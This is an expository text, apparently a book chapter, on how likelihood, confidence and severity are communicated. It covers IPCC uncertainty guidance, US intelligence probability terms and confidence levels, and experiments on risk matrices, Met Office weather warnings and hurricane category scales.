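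The rules also require each chapter to describe the evidence and agreement behind its main findings. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors can omit the qualifiers, as they did in 2007 when they called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

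### The odds that IPCC removed

Confidence levels used to have numerical definitions. In the previous guidance (IPCC, 2005), very high confidence meant at least a 9 out of 10 chance of being correct, high meant about 8 out of 10, medium about 5 out of 10, low about 2 out of 10, and very low less than 1 out of 10.

These odds largely duplicated the likelihood scale, which already had a term for probabilities above 90 percent and another for those near one half. They also gave "low confidence" an odd meaning. If "rainfall will increase" has a 2 out of 10 chance of being correct, "rainfall will not increase" has an 8 out of 10 chance. Low confidence in the first would then mean high confidence in the second, but scientists with poor data usually have little confidence in either. The 2005 guidance offered a separate table of evidence and agreement for such cases, though.

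The IPCC's three working groups used the scales differently. The physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on climate impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement. In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which had independently reviewed the IPCC, recommended against using confidence levels to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. For example, a claim that many species will suffer is too vague for anyone to check whether 8 out of 10 was the right probability.

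The new guidance kept the five confidence terms but removed the odds attached to them. In Annex B, the companion to the IPCC's *Annex A*, the heads of the working groups replied to the council that a qualitative scale keeps people from interpreting confidence as a subjective probability. That is too optimistic, because readers can still assign their own numbers to the terms.

The 2010 rules have lasted into the seventh assessment. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which organisers prepared for a February workshop, still cites them as the uncertainty guidance, though the panel has not endorsed the document. The IPCC then opened the first draft of the new physical science report to expert review from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026).

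Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) want to make the confidence ratings easier to check without replacing the scale. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, they propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the studies on a question by a stated method. In GRADE, a similar system used in medicine, reviewers look for five weaknesses, including biased studies, conflicting results and a tendency to publish only positive findings, so a reader can see what lowered the rating.

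### One finding in three versions

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes the IPCC's 2013 finding that climate sensitivity is "very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)". The table compares this statement with two shorter versions.

| Version | Finding | What it hides |
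|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | Sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed 6°C | The evidence is only moderately good |
| Confidence alone | Sensitivity does not exceed 6°C (medium confidence) | The authors allow a probability of up to 10 percent that it does |
| Both | Sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed 6°C (medium confidence) | How far the 10 percent limit might be wrong, and whether weak evidence or disagreement lowered the confidence |

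The first version would be misleading, because under the 2010 rules leaving out the confidence level implies that it is high. The second would be of little use to someone planning sea defences, who might ignore a probability of 1 percent but not one of 10 percent. The full version is the best of the three, but a planner still can't tell whether to prepare for a probability of 12 percent or 40 percent in case the assessment is wrong.

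### What "medium confidence" applies to

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* describes two readings of such findings, both from the philosopher of science Nicolas Wüthrich. On one reading, confidence and likelihood both measure how far the authors trust a finding, and they use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. If so, "very unlikely (medium confidence)" states two different levels of trust in the same finding. Under the 2005 odds, the chance that sensitivity stays below 6°C would be at least 90 percent on the likelihood scale and about 50 percent on the confidence scale.

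Wüthrich thinks the other reading is more common. It treats the likelihood as a result from a study or model and the confidence level as the authors' judgment about that result. This explains why there are two scales, but readers still have to combine them to get an overall probability. Suppose a model puts the probability of exceeding 6°C at 10 percent, and the authors think there is an even chance that the model is sound. If it is unsound, they would put the probability at 30 percent. Their overall probability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 percent, which is no longer "very unlikely". Readers can't do this calculation from the published finding, which includes neither the probability that the model is sound nor the probability of exceeding 6°C if it isn't.

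Confidence levels can also conflict when findings are combined. The same 2013 report states with high confidence that sensitivity is "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, meaning that the probability is at least 66 percent. The probability of exceeding 6°C is therefore at most about a third, which makes it "unlikely", and this conclusion should have the same high confidence as the finding it follows from. But the report gives only medium confidence for sensitivities above 6°C. The two findings conflict if each outcome has just one confidence level.

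### Trading precision for confidence

In 2018, Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed attaching confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. Scientists can then have medium confidence that the probability of exceeding 6°C is between 0 and 10 percent, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 33 percent. The same evidence can support both statements because the second is less precise. Scientists can therefore raise their confidence without new research by widening the range, but this makes the range less informative. A range of 0 to 100 percent deserves complete confidence but gives no information about the probability.

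To make this exact, they represent each confidence level by a set of probability distributions, and each set contains all the distributions in the sets for lower levels. Suppose scientists have five plausible distributions for climate sensitivity. Three have strong support and give probabilities of 3, 6 and 10 percent that it exceeds 6°C. The other two have weaker support and give 20 and 33 percent.

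| Confidence | Distributions included | Probability of exceeding 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The best-supported one | 6% |
| Medium | The three with strong support | 3–10% |
| High | All five | 3–33% |

Findings are consistent with each other if some nested arrangement of this kind could produce all of them. For example, authors can't have medium confidence in a range of 0 to 10 percent and high confidence in a range of 20 to 33 percent, because the high-confidence range has to include the medium-confidence one.

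This structure also helps with decisions. Suppose a city can spend 5 million pounds on defences that would prevent 30 million in damage if sensitivity exceeds 6°C. If the probability of that is 10 percent, the expected damage is 3 million, so the defences cost more than they save. If it is 33 percent, the expected damage is 9.9 million, so they are worth buying. In Hill's theory of decision making, higher stakes require more confidence. A city that could easily absorb the damage might therefore use the medium-confidence range and save its money. If the damage would bankrupt the city, it should use the high-confidence range, and a cautious council that planned for the top of that range would build the defences.

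### Objections to the two scales

Some risk researchers question the need for a confidence scale. Janzwood reports that Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn argue from the Bayesian view of probability as a degree of belief. On this view, confidence in a finding is a probability, so the IPCC has no reason to forbid authors from giving it a number.

Bradley and his co-authors reply with the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990 and 2013, although scientists had done a great deal of research in between. A government choosing between two policies with equal probabilities of success might reasonably prefer the one with more evidence behind it. A Bayesian can also represent this difference by calculating how much new data would change each probability, but a confidence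 scale lets authors report it when they can't do that calculation.

Katharine Mach and colleagues also propose that authors report only a likelihood wherever they can. This makes findings easier to read, but readers can no longer see the difference in evidence that Keynes had in mind.

The nested sets also don't define the confidence levels. On the same question, the high-confidence range must be wider than the medium-confidence range, but not by any particular amount. Confidence therefore remains an ordinal scale, even when the probabilities stated with it are exact. One team's "high" could be as cautious as another's "medium", so readers can't safely compare confidence levels from different chapters.

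Dethier raises the more basic difficulty that the IPCC's likelihoods mix two kinds of number. Some come from classical statistics, where a 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time in the long run. Others come from Bayesian studies, where a 90 percent interval has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value, given the data and prior assumptions. Interpreting a classical interval as a Bayesian one is a well-known mistake.

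The IPCC sometimes merges confidence and likelihood. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a 90 percent range of 0.89 to 1.17°C and a classical one gave 0.92 to 1.30°C. A third study gave 0.94 to 1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, and called the result, 0.8 to 1.3°C, "likely". This use of "likely" fits neither the Bayesian nor the classical definition of probability.

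Dethier proposes a "thin" reading, in which a likelihood is only a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, according to the best available method. This reading describes the IPCC's practice well and allows comparisons between different kinds of study, but Dethier acknowledges that it makes the practical implications harder to work out. The city in the example needs a real probability to calculate its expected damage. Bradley's ranges would help only if authors first converted their results into probabilities they were willing to act on.

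### How authors apply the rules

Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 authors and officials. In the two 2019 reports, on land and on oceans and ice, confidence levels made up 94 and 98.5 percent of the terms in the summaries for policymakers. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. Statements of low certainty also almost disappeared.

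Authors explained that the summaries had little space and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. Favoring high-confidence findings may suit a review of settled science, but it would be a bad practice in a warning system. Officials need to see the first reports of a dangerous virus, even though those reports will usually deserve low confidence.

The interviews also showed that the scales were only loosely connected. Most authors treated the grid as a way to convert evidence and agreement into confidence, but two thought that stating confidence also meant taking personal responsibility for the finding. One team could have expressed its glacier projections as likelihoods, but it considered the models too simple and reported medium confidence instead, which described the evidence but left out the probability. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on the IPCC's physical science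 reports, where likelihood terms are most common, so the interviews are weaker evidence of how those authors think.

A larger survey suggests that many experts depart from the written rules. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues contacted IPCC experts in 2018. The survey link drew 346 people, although many skipped questions. The 2010 rules recommend giving no confidence level to a finding with low evidence and low agreement, but only 12 percent declined to give one. Experts also gave somewhat more weight to evidence than to agreement.

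Physical scientists reported following the guidance most often, but only 16 of these scientists answered. Of those, 81 percent said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53 percent of social scientists. Some social scientists complained that the scales did not suit findings about human choices and values. One expert refused to use confidence levels, saying that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

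### How people read the terms

David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in different countries to translate the IPCC's likelihood terms into numbers. Kause and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people tend to interpret the terms in line with what they already believe and to give estimates nearer the middle of the scale. Budescu's group recommends printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)". Even specialists can mix up the ranges, since Kause's paper gives this example as "very likely (66–100%)", which is the IPCC's range for "likely".

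Kause's survey tested how experts interpret a likelihood term when a confidence level accompanies it. Experts gave a lower and an upper probability for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high and with medium confidence. They did this once for the terms alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports. The researchers counted a range as accurate if it fell within the IPCC's official band for the term.

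| Term | Official band | Accurate with high confidence | Accurate with medium confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 42% | 20% |

Medium confidence made the ranges about 3 percentage points wider and moved both ends toward 50 percent. The respondents contribute to IPCC reports, so other readers may well do worse. But the test was strict, because someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 90 percent would count as wrong.

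This result is compatible with the proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in which wider ranges go with more confidence, although Kause and colleagues think the two conflict. A wider range is more likely to contain the right probability, which is what matters in the proposal, but less likely to fit inside the official band, which is how the survey judged accuracy. An expert who reads "very unlikely (medium confidence)" as 0 to 25 percent may be widening the range until it seems trustworthy, as the proposal recommends.

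An agency can save readers that guesswork by publishing two ranges. In the hypothetical outbreak at the beginning, officials estimated a 10 percent probability of an imported case, with low confidence in their account. They could instead give a range of 5 to 20 percent with low confidence and a range of 1 to 50 percent with high confidence. A minister could then check whether the same precautions made sense across the wider range, and ask for more data only if they did not.

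## Stating confidence apart from likelihood: intelligence estimates

Climate scientists can describe an outcome as "very unlikely (medium confidence)". American intelligence analysts also have separate scales for likelihood and confidence, but their rules forbid using both in the same sentence. The ban followed years of confusion among the officials who read the analysts' reports.

### The rule and its seven bands

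The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
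| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Two later amendments dealt with annual training and with the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. Neither changed the bands.

The intelligence bands overlap only at their edges, unlike the climate panel's, so a 90 percent probability fits only one term, "very likely". The same word can also mean different things on the two scales. An event with a 60 percent probability is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist.

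Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on how well analysts understand the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a level but does not define the levels.

In the invented outbreak, analysts following the directive would write that an infected traveller is very unlikely to cross the border within three months. They would add in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgment because the laboratory has tested only a quarter of the suspected cases.

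### From Kent's table to the Iraq estimate

In 1964, Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, tried to standardize the meaning of likelihood words. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces his table, in which "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "chances about even" meant 50 percent, give or take about 10. The table had gaps. For example, 15 percent fell between "almost certainly not", which ended at about 12 percent, and "probably not", which began at about 20.

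In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried having analysts give a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, two generals who led the agency in that period, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

DIA then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence of what readers wanted, and it doesn't show whether the letters would have improved their decisions.

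The percentages lasted at least until August 1977. Marchio thinks they disappeared largely because their main supporters left government. Some analysts had also worried that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was, and one recalled that the agency had not consistently checked how accurate its judgments were.

Explicit confidence levels were uncommon until the early 2000s, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper later released by ODNI (2024). In October 2002, the intelligence agencies issued a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, in which they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. The estimate did not explain the phrase, which could have meant that the judgment was about 90 percent likely to be true, or that most analysts agreed it was more likely than not, at perhaps 60 percent. The United States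 invaded Iraq in 2003, and the search for the weapons was unsuccessful.

In 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, soon began adding a text box explaining the likelihood and confidence scales. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the question allowed a solid judgment. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts had serious concerns about a source.

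### What the estimates left unclear

Analysts did not always use the terms as defined. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme that distinguished likelihood from confidence at the start. In the main judgments, however, the analysts used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same prediction. They judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, but readers couldn't tell whether the chance that it had restarted was closer to 20 percent or 60 percent.

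Someone who learned from this estimate that "high confidence" meant "very probable" could reasonably conclude that "low confidence" meant "improbable".

Friedman and Zeckhauser also studied 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16, or 4 percent, expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Another 70 discussed several outcomes without indicating even roughly how likely each was, and 200 considered only one possibility. Only one, a 1990 estimate on the Soviet Union, listed more than two outcomes in a concise table with a probability for each. The sample ends more than a decade before the reforms, so these figures describe an older practice.

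The 2015 directive fixes part of the problem. The Iran estimate called it "unlikely" that the country could enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could mean a probability of 10 percent or 40 percent, with either high or low confidence. Under the directive, 10 percent is "very unlikely" and 40 percent is "unlikely", and a separate sentence can state the level of confidence.

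The directive is less useful for rare catastrophes because its lowest band starts at 1 percent, and it has no term for anything less likely. The risk that terrorists will capture a nuclear weapon in Pakistan within a year might be one in a hundred or one in a million, and those two probabilities would justify very different policies.

### Agencies with different definitions

In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, ordered that the council's reports and the president's daily briefing state probability and confidence separately. The directive extended this requirement to all the agencies two years later. But the university paper that ODNI released found that the confusion continued.

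Most agencies used three levels of confidence, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore report different levels. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, which made the level less informative. Senior officials had asked what the levels meant, especially when a sentence stated both a confidence level and a likelihood, although the paper does not measure how many officials misunderstood them.

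The paper calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain but that analysts have low confidence in this judgment. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* describes a very similar assessment that the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, gave President George W. Bush in 2007. Analysts were virtually certain that a building in Syria was a reactor for a weapons programme, but Hayden reported low confidence because they couldn't find the other facilities such a programme would need.

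Bush decided not to attack. He said his policy required an imminent threat, which was hard to show when confidence in the existence of a weapons programme was low. The low confidence therefore had much the same effect as a low probability, although nobody thought the programme was unlikely. This wasn't necessarily a misunderstanding, since a jury may also think a defendant is probably guilty but refuse to convict without reliable evidence.

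High certainty with little specific evidence can make sense in other cases too. A doctor can tell a patient, before doing any tests, that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it. Whether the doctor should report high or low confidence depends on whether general statistics count as good evidence, and the agencies would have to settle that kind of question in their definitions.

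### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable analysts could disagree about the probability, and how much the estimate could change with new information.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the last two matter. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. When President Barack Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

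Obama first heard about the compound in the autumn of 2010 and asked for more information. By the following spring, the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of delay increased the risk that the occupants would leave. The evidence was still inconclusive and the analysts still disagreed, but there was much less reason to wait.

To test whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in 2016. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a terrorist threat. In the hostage case, for example, the researchers randomly varied whether analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at 60 or 75 percent. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed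 significantly or hardly at all, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

All four details affected the answers. A higher probability, closer agreement and a lower chance of a change each increased support for action. Better evidence also increased it, but that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The table shows average support, on a scale from 1 to 7, for gathering more information before deciding.

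| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When new information could change the estimate, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When new information was unlikely to change it, they were much more willing to act if the analysts agreed. The second part of this pattern is harder to justify, because waiting does little good if it won't settle the disagreement. But officials might use the time to find out why the analysts disagree, as Obama did.

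In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence in each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. The differences also followed a consistent pattern across questions. For example, participants thought they had unusually good evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree about it.

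These experiments show that people can use the three parts when someone spells them out. Nobody in the first experiment received only the words "low confidence", so the experiments do not show how much worse officials do with a single label.

### The origin of COVID-19

The CIA's public judgment on the origin of COVID-19 stated confidence separately from likelihood. On January 25, 2025, the agency said it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin", according to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025). The agency added that both origins remained plausible.

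Official investigations had already reached different conclusions. Klepper (2025) reports in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that some had raised the possibility of a laboratory leak, while scientists thought the virus had most likely passed from bats to people through another animal. In 2023 the Energy Department had concluded, also with low confidence, that a leak was the most likely origin. The FBI director had said his agency thought so too.

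If the origin was either research-related or natural, the CIA's statement means that the probability of a research-related origin is above 50 percent. That could be 51 percent, which the directive calls a "roughly even chance", or 75 percent, which it calls "likely". The statement also compares likelihoods and gives a confidence level in the same sentence, which the directive tells analysts not to do in their reports.

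Anyone who takes "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" will think the CIA considers a laboratory origin less likely than a natural one, when it said the opposite. The mistake is easy to make because a person who has low confidence in a plan usually expects it to fail.

The clearest public misreading was a Daily Mail headline saying that the CIA now said COVID "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory. Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* judged that this misrepresented the assessment, since the agency had not reached a definite conclusion. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more accurate when he said the CIA had judged a leak the most plausible explanation. But he then said the most important thing was to make China "pay for unleashing a plague on the world", which would require much stronger evidence.

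The label also doesn't indicate whether better evidence is likely to arrive. Intelligence officials told Klepper that the question might never be resolved, because China had not cooperated. If it can't be resolved, low confidence is a poor reason to wait. But the CIA reached its new judgment by reanalysing old intelligence, so an estimate can change without new evidence.

A confidence level also does not show who influenced a judgment. In June 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released documents and alleged they showed that Anthony Fauci, formerly a leading government expert on infectious disease, had influenced assessments of Covid's origin (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). The directive separately requires analysts to describe their sources and explain why a judgment has changed.

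### What to publish beside the level

Keeping separate scales for likelihood and confidence is easiest for an agency that already has them. Stating the two in separate sentences makes them harder to confuse, and shared definitions would make the levels easier to compare. But the American agencies have revised their guidance many times without agreeing on what confidence means. Even if agencies used "low confidence" consistently, a minister could not tell from it whether the problem was poor evidence, disagreement or a test result due tomorrow.

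A probability range is more informative than a single percentage, and it addresses the old complaint that a single figure looks too precise. If one analyst says 60 percent and another 95 percent, publishing "60 to 95 percent" shows the disagreement. Analysts may still make their ranges too narrow. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), political psychologists often argue that national security officials are too certain of their judgments, although other scholars think professional cultures make them too cautious.

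An agency can check its numerical estimates against what happens, but it has to score them properly. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst who thinks a ruler has a 60 percent chance of staying in power. If she gets a point for each correct prediction, she does best to predict that he will stay, which gives her an expected score of 0.6. If her score is instead the probability she gave to the actual outcome, an honest estimate has an expected score of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while claiming certainty still gives her 0.6. A penalty equal to the square of the error removes this incentive to exaggerate, because her expected penalty is 0.24 if she says 60 percent and 0.40 if she says 100 percent.

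Saying how far new information could move the estimate is most useful for deciding when to act. Suppose a raid gains 100 points if the hostages are in the building and loses 100 if they are not. At a probability of 60 percent, raiding now has an expected value of 20. Analysts expect a week of surveillance to change the probability to either 90 or 30 percent, each equally likely. At 90 percent the raid would be worth 80, and at 30 percent the commander would call it off. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 40, minus any loss from the delay. If the surveillance could only change the probability to 62 or 58 percent, the commander would raid either way, so waiting would gain nothing.

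This forecast depends on how much time and money the agency can spend, so analysts have to state what further work they are assuming. They also still have to describe the evidence, because an official who has to justify a military strike or a quarantine needs to know what supports the estimate, even if no further information is coming.

A warning can include all of this in a few sentences. In the invented outbreak, officials could publish the range suggested earlier, mention the gap in testing, and add that the remaining results are due in two weeks. Those results might have a one in four chance of raising the estimate from 10 to 25 percent, and would otherwise lower it to 5 percent. The minister could then decide which precautions to take now and which to delay until the results arrive.

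## Testing what readers understand

In 2009 many people thought WHO's phase 6 meant the influenza virus had become deadlier, and readers can easily take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". Testing these terms on a few hundred people before officials used them in public might have exposed either mistake.

A trial of whether readers understand a combined alert level needs three tasks. Readers estimate the likelihood and severity behind a given level, rank cases whose order the designers already know, and choose an action that requires them to give something up. A randomly chosen comparison group does the same tasks but sees likelihood and severity separately.

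The test cases should include some that have the same alert level but call for different actions, such as the port's two threats, only one of which justified hiring the salvage crew. If readers who see the separate figures can tell these cases apart and readers who see only the level can't, the level leaves out information they need. If both groups choose equally well, the shorter warning is good enough.

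### Risk matrix formats

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two flood risks and answered easy questions, such as which risk was more likely. They then answered 18 harder ones, such as which of two risks a flood scheme had reduced more. These were harder because each band covered values five times as large as the one below. A fall from band 4 (5 to 25 percent) to band 3 (1 to 5 percent) is therefore much larger than a fall from band 3 to band 2 (0.2 to 1 percent).

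The first experiment compared three matrix designs with a short paragraph of text. People who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of the harder questions correctly, compared with 7.2 for those who read the text, but this difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.8, a small but statistically significant improvement on the text. The text also gave likelihood and impact separately, so the experiment compared ways of displaying two ratings and did not test the effect of merging them.

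In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the bands 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. They told everyone that each band was five times the previous one, but the second set of labels still raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.41, about four times the smallest effect the experiment was designed to detect. It was still 0.34 after the researchers removed questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis. The labels mattered more than the grid, because people given text with the second set of labels and a separate key scored 10.9, about as well as those given the best matrix.

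Multiplying the new labels ranks risks in the same order as adding the band numbers, which, as described earlier, is the right method for equal-ratio bands. But the labels are accurate only if the ratios between bands are real. The UK's national risk register, the model for the experiment, has numerical bands for likelihood but only ordered categories for impact. Labelling a limited impact 1 and a catastrophic one 625 would imply that the second is 625 times as severe, which nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this danger of false precision.

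Asking people which format they like is a poor way to choose one. In the second experiment, 42 percent of participants preferred the ordinary labels and 35 percent preferred the ones that worked better.

Colour can distort decisions too. In later studies by the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a manager might pay more to turn an amber risk yellow than for a larger reduction that left it amber. The group recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

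### One colour for two kinds of weather

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, issues yellow, amber and red warnings from a matrix of likelihood and impact. Red always means that severe impacts are likely. Amber can mean that moderate impacts are likely or that severe ones are possible but unlikely. Yellow, according to the Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised*, can mean minor disruption or potentially severe impacts "with lower confidence", although the matrix shows likelihood rather than confidence. The *Weather warnings guide* tells readers to check which box in the matrix is ticked, but the matrix is under "Further Details", and news reports usually give only the colour.

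*Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings* (Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, 2018) reports an experiment on how much the tick matters. The participants were 341 students at the University of Exeter, who were paid according to their decisions. In each of 60 rounds, they could spend 500 tokens to move goods into a warehouse or leave them and risk storm damage. Some saw only a warning colour, and others saw the matrix with the correct cell ticked. All knew the damage at each impact level but had to learn the probabilities from experience.

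The researchers also varied the damage. In some rounds every storm would do about 1,000 tokens of damage, so the right choice depended on likelihood. In others the damage rose from 400 to 1,600 tokens between the second and third impact levels, so the right choice depended mostly on severity.

| What mattered most | Warning | Expected tokens with perfect play | Expected tokens from actual choices | Choices that were best given full information |
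|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Ticked matrix | 1,566 | 1,538 | 82% |
| Likelihood | Colour only | 1,533 | 1,495 | 64% |
| Severity | Ticked matrix | 1,587 | 1,549 | 86% |
| Severity | Colour only | 1,578 | 1,542 | 86% |

When severity mattered most, students who saw only a colour chose as well as those who saw the full matrix. They needed little information beyond the colour, since a perfect player would have lost only about 9 tokens a round by not seeing the tick in the matrix. When likelihood mattered most, that loss rose to about 33 tokens, and students lost another 38 through their own mistakes. A better explanation of the colours could reduce the mistakes, but avoiding the 33-token loss would require showing more detail.

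Across all rounds, the matrix raised expected earnings by only about 1.4 percent. Students who saw it followed the colour more than the tick, so adding detail beside a level doesn't guarantee people will use it.

*The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023) tested the warnings on 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. Participants imagined wind warnings for their own area that showed a colour alone, a colour with a sentence about likelihood and impact, or a colour with that sentence and the matrix. Among those who saw only colours, 26 percent were more concerned by yellow than by amber, and 12 percent by yellow than by red.

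The table gives average responses to amber warnings. The first three ratings run from 0 to 100, and intention to take precautions runs from 1 to 5.

| Amber warning | Likelihood | Severity | Concern | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 58 | 54 | 54 | 3.2 |
| Text: moderate impacts likely | 60 | 56 | 51 | 3.1 |
| Text: severe impacts unlikely | 51 | 52 | 46 | 3.0 |
| Matrix: moderate impacts likely | 65 | 63 | 61 | 3.4 |
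| Matrix: severe impacts unlikely | 53 | 60 | 54 | 3.2 |

People noticed the difference in likelihood but rated the severe event as less severe than the moderate one. The wording of the question may partly explain this. It asked how severe they expected the impacts to be, and someone who thinks a storm will probably miss may reasonably answer "not very". Even so, a forecaster who adds "severe impacts are unlikely" to draw attention to a possible disaster may make people less worried.

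The matrix made warnings seem more severe than colour alone did, whichever cell was ticked, so some of its effect may have come from the picture rather than the information. Neither extra format changed intentions significantly compared with colour alone. For red warnings, the format made no significant difference to any rating, because red has only one meaning.

The research group's latest summary, *Using categories to communicate risk information* (Leeds University Business School, 2026), recommends that warnings of unlikely but severe events tell people exactly what to do, such as to keep checking the forecast. Specific advice is better than amber alone, because the Met Office's *When and why do we issue weather warnings* advises people to change their plans at amber, which may be too much for a storm that will probably miss them.

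### Hurricane categories

The Saffir-Simpson scale, used in the United States, rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by sustained wind speed alone. It leaves out rain and storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Surge causes about 49 percent of deaths from US hurricanes, rain 27 percent and wind 8 percent, according to figures cited in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Hurricane Katrina was Category 3 in 2005 but killed more than 1,800 people, largely through flooding.

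Cassie O'Connor, a researcher quoted in WUSF's *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (2025), said that people mostly rely on the hurricane wind scale to decide whether to evacuate, and that many therefore take low-category storms less seriously. The scale would do little harm if people used it only to judge wind.

The proposed Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5 and combines them under three rules:

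- The final category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
- Two hazards with the same rating of 3 or more raise the result to one category above that rating.
- The top category, 6, requires either two ratings of 5 or two of 4 and one of 5.

This modifies the highest-value rule so that several serious hazards count for more than a single one. Ratings of (4, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3) both give Category 4, so events X and Y, whose order was disputed earlier, rank equally. The table shows the results of applying the rules to four of the experiment's invented storms.

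| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Current category | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Psi | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Phi | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Theta | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
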